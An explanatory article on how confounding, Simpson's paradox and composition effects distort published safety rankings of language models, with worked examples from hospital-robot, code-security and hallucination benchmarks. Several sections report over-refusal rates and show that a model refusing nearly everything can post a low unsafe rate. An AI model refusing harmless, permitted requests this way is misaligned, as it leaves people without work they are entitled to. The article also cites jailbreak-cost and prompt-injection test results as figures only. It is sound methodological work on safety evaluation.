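# Confounding and composition effects in comparisons of AI models' safety

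## What is being compared when AI models are ranked by safety?

A safety ranking orders language models by how often they do something harmful in a test. Evaluation companies, research groups and academics publish these rankings, and readers use them to choose a product, judge the company behind it, or argue about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A gap between two entries may come from the way a company trains its models, but it may also come from the models' size, age or general ability, the filters around them, or the choice of test questions. Safety rankings are therefore open to confounding, in which the groups being compared also differ in something else that affects the outcome, and to composition effects, in which a gap between two averages comes from the mix of items being averaged.

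### From prompt to unsafe rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the procedure formally. Testers send a prompt P to a system L, which runs under settings φ such as its standing instructions and its temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words). The system returns a response R = L(P; φ). A judge J then reads the prompt and the response, and returns 1 if the response counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. The unsafe rate is the average of these verdicts over n prompts:

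unsafe rate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

"Attack success rate" and "violation rate" are versions of the same quantity. The judge can be a person or a simple search for telltale words, but it is often a language model that scores other models' answers, called a judge model.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot. They used a language model to help write 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, from ignoring an emergency alarm to taking controlled drugs. Each model received a description of the patient room, a list of eleven robot skills and one instruction, and could either return a plan of action or refuse. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared every response with the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. A response counted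 as a violation if the judge found at least one breach. The mean violation rate was 54.4%, and rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

Judge models make mistakes, which can distort a ranking when a judge's error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both respond harmfully to half the prompts, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. A system's expected score is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate of harmful responses, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If the judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for one system, that system scores 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the other, that system scores 60%, fourteen points higher, even though the two are equally safe.

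A model that refuses everything also scores well if only its unsafe rate is measured. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index on 1 December, gives this as the reason for testing harmless requests too. Nakao and Takemoto measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by rewriting each of their 270 instructions into a harmless twin of similar length and structure. They found a mean over-refusal rate of 11.9%. XSTest, a widely used set of 450 prompts, takes a similar approach. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes it as pairing requests that only sound dangerous with similar requests that are dangerous.

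The most cautious models are not necessarily the safest. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 29.7%. Airavata, an Indian model, had high rates of both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

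Nakao and Takemoto likewise found no significant correlation between violations and over-refusal across their 72 models. Among the seven Claude models, however, versions with fewer violations tended to over-refuse more (a rank correlation of −0.89), and the seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern. A correlation can thus be strong within a group of models but disappear when groups are pooled. It can even reverse, which is called Simpson's paradox.

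### Three claims from one table

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a current example of a public safety table. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for misuse, has posted reports there on 78 models, arranged by developer and marked as open or closed weights. In the November 2026 reports, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

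Those figures describe what happened in a set of tests. Readers usually want to conclude more than that, and they might make any of three claims. The product claim is that GPT-6.2 Astra, as currently available, is safer to use than Gemini 4 Neon. The developer claim is that OpenAI's training makes models safer than Google DeepMind's training does. The model-type claim is that one kind of model, such as closed, large or recent models, is safer than the rest.

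Chouldechova and colleagues compare this step to a drug trial. If 65% of patients survive three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new drug is better extends the result to other patients, and also judges three-year survival to be the right measure of "better". In safety testing, how far a claim must generalise depends on which of the three it is. The product claim extends the result from the test prompts to the prompts that real users and attackers will send. The developer claim must also cover models outside the roster (the set of models that a comparison tests), including ones the developer has yet to build. The model-type claim must hold across developers.

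The product claim is the easiest to support. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break the safeguards of four leading models under the same test conditions. The safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. A buyer can use that result without knowing what caused it.

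Claims about developers' commitment to safety tend to rest on much less evidence than they appear to. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, ran 900 conversations with each of seven models and found the Llama 2 models safest and the Mistral and Phi-3 models significantly less safe. They attribute the difference to how far each developer prioritises safety. The seven models were two from each of those three families, plus GPT-4o. Although the 6,300 conversations provide a lot of evidence about these models, they provide very little about their developers' priorities. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks thirteen families and suggests, more cautiously, that the better scores of newer Qwen models "may reflect" a greater commitment to safety by the Qwen team. That is possible, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways.

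The CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* compares kinds of model. Nakao and Takemoto also found a higher median violation rate for open-weight models (72.8% across 46 models) than for closed ones (23.7% across 26). But their closed models came from three large developers, while their open-weight models included some with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

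The same table can support a claim about a product and mislead readers about its developer. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would use them that way. The closed models may therefore benefit from system-level safeguards, which are filters and classifiers that a developer runs around a model, separate from the refusals trained into it. Suppose model X's own refusals fail on 25 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter stops 20 of the resulting answers. Model Y's refusals fail on 15, and it has no filter. X then lets through 5 harmful answers and Y lets through 15, even though Y's own refusals fail less often.

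| Model | How testers reach it | Unsafe rate in the table | Unsafe rate of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (closed) | Developer's service, with filter | 5% | 25% |
| Y (open-weight) | Tester's own computer, no filter | 15% | 15% |

A published table would contain only the 5% and the 15%. If harmful answers are the worry, X as sold is a better choice than Y as downloaded. But it would be wrong to conclude that X's developer is better at training safe models, when Y's developer is.

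### Answers within models, models within developers

In safety data, each answer comes from a model, each model belongs to a family (a line of related models from one developer, such as Claude, Llama or Qwen), and each family belongs to a developer. Nakao and Takemoto include two families from Google. The closed Gemini models averaged a violation rate of 28.0%, and the open-weight Gemma models averaged 64.4%. A single score for Google would therefore vary with the proportion of Gemini to Gemma models, even if the models themselves stayed the same. It would be about 37% with three Gemini models for every Gemma model, and about 55% with the proportions reversed.

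Results from the same layer also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent results would. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, released a safety table for AI agents in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to each of 15 open-weight models five times, for a total of 55,125 runs. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often, in 44.2% of its runs. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once on 1 − 0.558⁵ of the requests, or about 95%. It actually did so on 68.3%. Some requests get through nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a fifth run of the same request adds much less information than a new request would.

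Models within a family can be just as alike. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming skill inside a game engine, covers 13 models from four families. It does not treat the models as independent, because versions in a family share training data, tooling and later training. Differences between families accounted for about four fifths of the spread in ability. The pattern looks less regular for safety. In Nakao and Takemoto's data, the Claude models were close together (a standard deviation of 5.9 points), while the Gemma models were scattered (25.3 points).

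Models from different developers also differ in more than their safety training, and more data of the same sort would not fix this. In a drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. With AI models, each developer decides how large a model to build, when to release it and how to train it for safety, and testers see only the combined result.

A developer's average also depends on which of its models are tested. Nakao and Takemoto tested Claude models only from the 4, 4.5 and 4.6 generations, but their GPT models went back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a violation rate of 93.3%. The GPT models averaged 36.9%, and would have averaged about 32% without GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude's average of 13.5% would still be far lower, but part of the published gap comes from including an older GPT model.

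The same study also includes a comparison that is closer to an experiment. Nakao and Takemoto paired 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they were built from, which holds the underlying model fixed while the later training varies. The violation rate fell in only seven of the 14 pairs, and the average drop across all pairs was small, at 3.4 points. The direction of the change depended on the product line. The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Unlike a plain ranking of families, this comparison provides some evidence that later training itself affects safety.

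### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Epidemiologists have the same problem with patients who choose their own treatments, and three of their terms are useful here.

A confounder is a factor that affects both which group a model belongs to and its safety score, distorting comparisons between the groups. Model size can be a confounder when closed and open-weight models are compared. Very large models are expensive to build, which gives developers a reason to keep them closed, and large models also tend to refuse more harmful requests. Size can therefore widen the gap between the two groups even if closing the weights doesn't make a model safer.

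A mediator is a factor through which a developer's choices affect the score. For example, training models on disguised requests makes them better at spotting such requests, which lowers their unsafe rate. Comparing only models that are equally good at spotting them would therefore remove part of the training's real effect.

A collider is a factor that two others influence, and selecting on it creates a false association between them. Suppose a leaderboard lists only models that are highly capable or unusually safe. The listed models that aren't highly capable will all be unusually safe, so capability will appear to reduce safety even if the two are unrelated among models in general. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that adjusting for a collider can bias a comparison, as can failing to adjust for a confounder.

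A causal diagram shows how such factors are related, using an arrow for each assumed cause. In a diagram for safety rankings, arrows run from the developer to size, release date, safety training and capability, and from each of these to the safety score. Arrows also run among these four factors, because larger and newer models are usually more capable, and newer models get newer methods of safety training.

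*Causal evidence in health decision making* points out that leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This diagram has no arrow straight from developer to score, so it assumes that the developer makes no difference once size, date, training and capability are the same. That could be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judge models favour their own output, and in Nakao and Takemoto's study GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models under test. Filters around a closed model would also need a separate path.

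In this diagram, the product claim covers all the paths together, and a buyer does not need to separate them. The developer claim, in the form that interests most people, covers only the path through safety training. The model-type claim concerns the arrows from size or release date, or an extra factor for closed weights.

The role of a factor therefore depends on the claim, a point that *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* makes about causal diagrams in general. If the question is whether it matters at all which developer built a model, the model's size is a mediator, because building large models is one of the things a developer does. If the question is whether safety training works, size is a confounder, because a developer that can afford very large models can probably afford more safety training too. The choice of what to adjust for has to be based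 on the claim and on knowledge of how developers build their models and how testers pick them. It cannot be based on the scores alone because, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes, confounding, mediation and collider bias can all produce the same regression coefficient.

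## How can pooling results reverse a safety ranking?

A developer's overall unsafe rate is an average across all the trials testers ran on its models. It depends on how often models in each size class do something harmful and on how the trials are split among the size classes. If that split differs enough between two developers, the one whose models are safer in every size class can still have the higher overall unsafe rate.

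### A worked reversal

In this invented example, testers run 1,000 trials on developer A's models and 1,000 on developer B's.

| Unsafe responses | Small models | Large models | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 360 of 900 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) |
| Developer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) |

A's models are safer in both classes, by 10 points among small models and by 5 among large ones. But A's pooled rate is twice B's. This is Simpson's paradox, and it follows from the fact that a pooled rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, with each subgroup's share of the trials as its weight:

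A: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

B: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 15% = 18.5%

Small models do badly whoever makes them, and they supply nine tenths of A's trials but only one tenth of B's.

The imbalance doesn't have to be this extreme. With B's trials unchanged, A's pooled rate passes 18.5% once small models supply more than about 28% of its trials. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) shows that no reversal can occur if each subgroup makes up the same share of A's trials as of B's.

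Pooling can reverse a ranking only if the developers' rates also overlap. A can look worse only because its small models (40%) do worse than B's large ones (15%). If every model from one developer is safer than every model from another, no change in the mix can reverse their order. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot study, for example, all the Llama models had violation rates above 60%, while the mean and spread of the Claude rates imply that no Claude model was above 30%.

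The encyclopedia gives an example from early Covid-19 data. A larger share of patients with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's patients were older, and older patients died more often.

Full reversals are rare in random data. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the probability was no more than about 3%. However, testers do not choose models at random, and a pooled gap can mislead even without a reversal. Suppose that both A's and B's small models had unsafe rates of 40%, and their large models had rates of 10%. The same trial counts would then give pooled rates of 37% for A and 13% for B, a gap of 24 points even though their models are equally safe at each size.

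Averaging the models' scores instead of pooling their trials changes the weights but does not remove them. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a ratio of totals equals the average of the separate ratios if either all the denominators or all the ratios are equal. If A has one small model with 900 trials and one large model with 100, pooling gives 37% and averaging the two scores gives 25%. If A has nine small models and one large one, with 100 trials each, both methods give 37%. A developer's average therefore depends on which models are in the roster, even when every model is tested equally.

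### Standardising the mix and splitting the gap

Standardisation recomputes each developer's average with the same subgroup weights. With half the weight on each size class, the example becomes:

A: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

B: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5%

A now leads by 7.5 points. Other weights would change the size of the lead. With A's mix for both developers, the scores are 37% for A and 46.5% for B. With B's mix, they are 13% and 18.5%. A leads under any shared weights because its rate is lower in both classes.

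When each developer leads in one class, the overall ranking depends on how the classes are weighted. If A's large models had an unsafe rate of 20% instead of 10%, A would lead by 10 points among small models and trail by 5 among large ones. It would lead overall only if small models carried more than a third of the weight. In a case like this, readers need the separate rates.

Demographers use a related formula to split a gap between two averages into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates. Let w be a subgroup's share of a developer's trials and r its unsafe rate, and sum over the subgroups:

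pooled gap = Σ (w_A − w_B) × (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B) × (w_A + w_B)/2

The first sum, the composition effect, multiplies the difference in shares by the average of the two developers' rates. The second sum multiplies the difference in rates by the average share.

| Part of A's gap over B, in points | Composition | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | (0.9 − 0.1) × 45 = +36 | (40 − 50) × 0.5 = −5 |
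| Large models | (0.1 − 0.9) × 12.5 = −10 | (10 − 15) × 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Total | +26 | −7.5 |

A's larger share of small models adds 26 points to its score relative to B's, and its lower rates subtract 7.5, which gives the 18.5-point gap. The formula averages A's and B's figures because the split would otherwise depend on whose figures the analyst chose. The difference in mix adds 24 points at A's rates and 28 at B's.

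*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) provides a real case from a benchmark of code security. Shaw asked language models to write infrastructure code, the files that set up cloud servers, storage and permissions. The benchmark used 100 tasks and 12 configurations of nine models, some of which ran in more than one reasoning mode. Three scanning programs looked for security flaws in the models' code and in 634 files written by people. Shaw then divided the number of findings by the number of resources, such as servers or storage buckets, that each file set up.

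Large files have fewer findings per resource. Human files with one resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.10. The models' files for complex tasks set up about 50 resources on average, while the human files set up about five. On those complex tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a median of 0.68 findings per resource, apparently better than the human median of 1.00. But when Shaw compared files of similar size, every configuration did worse than the human files, by a factor of 3.21 to 3.87.

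Standardised results also depend on how the analyst sorts tasks into subgroups. Shaw sorted the tasks by whether their wording asked for a secure setup, an insecure one or neither. An outside auditor, Lokesh Chauhan, sorted the same tasks under different rules, and the two agreed on 75 of the 100. For tasks that asked for neither, the models' files had 4.01 times as many findings per resource as the human files under Shaw's sorting, but 2.50 times as many under Chauhan's.

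### When the pooled figure is the right one

Standardising does not always improve a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains when to split the data and when to pool them, starting with a drug trial of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. Yet recovery rates were higher with the drug among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The difference disappears in the pooled data because women recovered less often than men and made up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

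Gender is therefore a confounder, since the drug cannot change it. The right method is to take the recovery rate within each gender and weight it by that gender's share of all the patients:

p(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ p(recovery | drug, gender) × p(gender)

The "do" marks what would happen if doctors gave everyone the drug, rather than what happened to the people who took it. The formula gives a recovery rate of about 51% with the drug and 47% without it in the drug trial. It also gives the standardised scores of 25% and 32.5% for developers A and B, because half of the 2,000 trials involve small models and half involve large ones.

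Birth control pills are a different case. They can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Pregnancy is therefore a mediator. To measure the pill's overall effect on clots, researchers should not separate pregnant women from the rest, because that would leave out the protection that comes from preventing pregnancy.

Whether to split the results by model size also depends on the question. Suppose a hospital needs a small model that will run on its own computers. It will use a small model whichever developer it chooses, so it should compare the unsafe rates for small models, 40% for A and 50% for B, and choose A. Now suppose another hospital plans to sign up with one developer and let staff use whatever model that developer supplies by default. If A supplies a small model 90% of the time and B supplies a large one 90%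 of the time, this hospital should expect unsafe rates of 37% from A and 18.5% from B, so it should choose B.

Both hospitals read the table correctly. Their answers can differ for a reason explained by a principle that the encyclopedia credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it must also make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. For the hospital that takes the default, choosing a developer changes those sizes, so the principle does not apply.

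The pooled figure suits that hospital only because the trials have the same mix as its future use. Testers may choose their mix for other reasons, such as small models being cheaper to run. The pooled score then has weights that match nobody's use, so it is a poor guide even for a buyer who wants the developer's total effect.

### Correlations within and across families

Pooling can also hide a relationship between two scores. Nakao and Takemoto found a trade-off between violations and over-refusal within two model families, with a rank correlation of −0.89 for Claude and −0.82 for Gemini, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Across all 72 models, the correlation was only −0.10.

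Six invented models show how pooling can reverse a correlation. Family P's models have unsafe rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and over-refusal rates of 20%, 15% and 10%. Family Q's have unsafe rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, and over-refusal rates of 30%, 25% and 20%. Within each family, the correlation between the two rates is −1. Across all six models it is +0.58, because Q's models are generally worse on both measures.

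Some real models also do badly on both over-refusal and medical ethics. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest over-refusal rate in the study, at 57.0%, and like every other Llama model it violated medical ethics in more than 60% of cases. A model that is poor at distinguishing harmful instructions from harmless ones can easily do badly on both tests. Adding such models to a pool of more capable ones makes any trade-off among the capable ones look weaker.

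The within-family correlations are therefore more useful to someone choosing between versions of Claude, who should expect a version with fewer violations to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the newest Claude generation in the study, refused 33.5% and 25.9% of these instructions, more than the other Claude models. Newer models are not always more cautious, though. Among the Gemini models, the older 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro had high over-refusal rates of 46.3% and 34.4%.

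With only seven models per family, a standard approximation gives wide 95% intervals for the correlations, from −0.98 to −0.43 for Claude and from −0.97 to −0.18 for Gemini. Nakao and Takemoto also examined these two families because they had already noticed a pattern in them, and they report no such correlations for the others. Simpson's paradox, strictly defined, requires the relationship to hold in every subgroup, so their result is better described as masking, in which a pooled figure hides a relationship that exists in some subgroups.

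Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found masking in a study of bias, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They trained three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid gender stereotypes, then tested them on BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance. Half the questions contain enough information to answer, and for the rest the correct choice is an option such as "unknown".

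With both halves pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on the questions without enough information, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three, and gains on the answerable questions hid these losses. Averaged over the attributes, Mistral 7B gained 26.4 points on the answerable questions and only 2.8 on the others. Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but it is also masking, because accuracy fell in only one of the two halves. The drop in that half is more worrying because a model can get those questions wrong only by picking out a person without evidence or by giving no valid answer.

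### Rates that use a different denominator for each model

Subgroups based on size or question type are fixed before a test begins. Some published rates instead use a subgroup that depends on the model's own answers, so the denominator differs from model to model.

The "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, is a prominent example. Models can answer a question or decline it. Most tests give wrong answers no penalty, which, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the launch, encourages models to attempt every question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, therefore measured guessing separately from accuracy. The current version has three main figures:

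accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly has a smaller denominator, so each wrong answer raises its rate more.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The 12-point difference means that it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 12 are among the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. This table compares it with an invented model that knows much less.

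| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Invented model | 30 | 21 | 49 | 30% |

The invented model gives 75% more wrong answers, yet its hallucination rate is about half as high. A model's rate can also rise because it has learned something. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate becomes 10/20, or 50%, with no new wrong answers.

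The hallucination rate is still useful for judging how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, but it is calculated on a different set of questions for each model. A strong model's set contains only the hard questions it missed, while a weak model's also contains many easier ones. Someone who wants to know how often they will receive false information needs the wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly.

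In an early September snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a net score of 43, so it gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 73% (24 of the 33 questions it did not answer correctly). MiniCPM5-1B did give fewer wrong answers, at most one per 100 questions, but a model can achieve that by declining nearly everything, just as it can get a low unsafe rate by refusing nearly everything.

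Sometimes the hallucination rate and the total number of wrong answers move in the same direction. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose four points. Since the share of questions not answered correctly also fell, the total number of wrong answers must have dropped by more than 44%.

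Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported Gemini 4 Carbon as the model "least likely to hallucinate". Artificial Analysis' current page gives a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, with the tiny LFM3-1.7B next at 8%. The claim also holds against Claude Fable 5.2, which gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, because a 4% rate allows at most four. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, but neither has one of the three lowest hallucination rates.

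A rate that ignores correct answers has the advantage of staying the same when testers remove questions that a model got right. Version 1.1 of the test, launched in October, left out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and this lowered most net scores. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the testers remove 20 questions that it got right, its net score falls to 25, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%.

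The same issue arises in safety testing if testers calculate the rate of harmful answers using only the requests that a model did not refuse. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to four of the other five. A second model refuses 50 and gives harmful answers to 20 of the other 50. The first model's rate is 80% and the second's is 40%, even though the first gives a fifth as many harmful answers.

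Raw totals can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model look safe when it did not do the task. In Shaw's benchmark, Microsoft's small phi3 model had the fewest security findings of any configuration because it wrote almost no code that set up resources. Its rate of findings per resource was the highest, at 4.64 times that of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Missing results

A test sometimes yields no score because the model refuses to take part, hits a usage quota, runs out of space before it finishes or returns output that the scoring software cannot read. Each failure leaves an empty cell in the table of models and tasks, and testers have to decide how to handle it.

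Dropping every task where any model lacks a usable result ensures that all the models are compared on the same tasks, but it quickly shrinks the dataset. If each of 12 models independently failed to give a usable result on 5% of tasks, about 54% of the tasks would remain. With a failure rate of 20%, about 7% would remain.

In Shaw's benchmark, no task had a usable result from every configuration. The models produced 1,196 of the 1,200 files, but findings per resource cannot be calculated for a file with no readable resources, and hardly any of phi3's files had them. Shaw therefore could not compute the Friedman test, a standard check on whether several models differ. The test ranks all the models on each task and compares their average ranks, so it needs tasks with no missing results.

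Shaw used the Skillings–Mack test instead, which ranks the configurations that have results on each task and adjusts for the number missing. The results gave strong evidence of differences on both simple and complex tasks. Shaw then compared the configurations in pairs, using every task for which both had a result. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 10 of the 66 pairs differed significantly on simple tasks and 9 on complex ones.

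These methods cannot correct for results that are not missing at random. If a model tends to produce unreadable output on the most dangerous requests, its remaining results come from an easier set. In an invented test of 100 harmful requests, model M gives 20 harmful answers, 60 refusals and 20 unreadable outputs, while model N gives 23 harmful answers and 77 refusals.

| How testers treat unreadable output | Model M | Model N |
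|---|---|---|
| Count it as safe | 20% | 23% |
| Leave it out | 25% | 23% |
| Count it as harmful | 40% | 23% |

M ranks ahead of N under one rule and behind it under the other two. The uncertainty grows with the share of results that are missing. On InjecAgent, a test of hidden attacks on AI agents, valid output has ranged from 38.7% to 100% of cases. If only 38.7% of cases produced valid output and 10% of those were harmful, the harmful rate across all cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

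Whether to count an unreadable plan as safe depends on the claim. If a robot cannot carry out such a plan, the plan does no harm, so counting it as safe gives the right figure for the product as it stands. But it would be wrong to credit the model's safety training for that figure, because better formatting could turn the same failures into harmful actions.

Formatting can also affect measured progress. Paraschou and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions, including those the model didn't answer in a valid format. The share of age questions that Mistral 7B answered in a valid format rose by 10.6 percentage points after training, so some of its apparent gain in fairness may come from following the answer format.

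Mistakes in handling missing data can be hard to spot because the resulting numbers often look reasonable. Shaw found that the benchmark's software had at one stage scored tasks with no output as having zero vulnerabilities, which gave models better scores for failing. Another error replaced the resource counts with a constant, which made a −14% difference appear as +2,528%. Shaw recommends checking derived counts against the original files, and has published those files and a record of which scans ran so that others can do this.

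## How much of the gap between families comes from size and release date?

Sorting models into size classes corrects for size, but families also differ in release date. To correct for both, researchers usually fit a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the other held fixed. Nakao and Takemoto fitted one to their hospital-robot results and found almost no difference between families of open-weight models after accounting for size and release date.

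### The gaps before adjustment

The unadjusted differences between families are large.

| Family | Weights | Mean violation rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Closed | 13.5% | 5.9 points |
| Gemini | Closed | 28.0% | 8.0 points |
| GPT | Closed | 36.9% | 21.1 points |
| Qwen | Open | 63.4% | 18.9 points |
| Gemma | Open | 64.4% | 25.3 points |
| Llama | Open | 80.7% | 11.1 points |

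Nakao and Takemoto call family a "strong determinant" of safety. They base this on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the models together and compares the families' average ranks. The p-value was below one in ten million.

Newer models had lower violation rates, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate across all 72 models. The pattern also held within closed models (−0.40) and within open-weight models (−0.46). Larger models also had lower violation rates, but the correlation was weaker (−0.36 among the 46 open-weight models). The trend over time was steady for Claude and GPT and uneven for Gemini and Qwen.

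The families have different mixes of model size and age. The Llama entries all come from, or build on, Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma entries include much newer generations. Meta released fewer than 17 chat models in those three generations, so some of the 17 Llama entries must be medical models that other organisations built from Llama. The 80.7% average therefore reflects more than Meta's safety training.

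### The regression step by step

The regression leaves out closed models, because their developers do not publish sizes, and DeepSeek, which had only one model in the study. That leaves 45 models from four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. Nakao and Takemoto used a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats results as nested, in this case models within families:

violation rate = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × date + u(family) + e(model)

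Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, so every tenfold increase counts the same. Date is the number of days since the release of the oldest model. Both are measured in standard deviations from the mean across models. The term u is how far a family as a whole sits above or below what its models' sizes and dates predict, and e is the remaining difference for each model. The regression estimates the variance of u across families.

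| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| β₀, average model | 0.692 | 0.648 to 0.735 |
| β₁, size | −0.105 | −0.154 to −0.055 |
| β₂, release date | −0.130 | −0.176 to −0.085 |
| Variance of u, between families | below 0.001 | not given |
| Variance of e, between models | 0.022 | not given |

The paper calls the two effects standardised, but only size and date are in standard deviations. The violation rate is still a proportion, so −0.105 means the rate is 10.5 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of size. For a model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer than average, the equation gives 69.2 − 10.5 − 13.0 = 45.7%. For a model smaller and older by the same amounts, it gives 92.7%.

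For a model two standard deviations smaller and older than average, the equation predicts a violation rate of 116%, which is impossible. Nakao and Takemoto therefore also modeled the odds of a violation across the 12,150 individual responses, which keeps predicted rates from exceeding 100%. The odds fell by about 46% for each standard deviation larger in size and by half for each standard deviation later in release date. The variance between families was again effectively zero.

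The last two rows of the table show that models of the same size and age still differ a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Almost none of this remaining variation is between families. Nakao and Takemoto infer that size and recency largely explain the gaps between the open-weight families, but they call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive" because there are so few families.

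### How much weight the zero can bear

Four families are too few to estimate a variance precisely. Suppose the true standard deviation between families, around what size and date predict, were 5 points. In a simplified version of this design, with four equal families and the same spread between models, the estimated variance would still be zero about 27% of the time. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, that would happen about 8% of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against large family effects but weak evidence against modest ones.

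Overlap between family and release date makes their effects harder to separate. If family P had three models from 2024, all with a violation rate of 80%, and family Q had three from 2026, all at 50%, either date or family could explain the whole 30-point gap. Only a family with models from both years could separate the two explanations. The real data are better because Qwen and Gemma each span several generations, but the Llama group makes up more than a third of the 45 models, and all its base models date from 2024.

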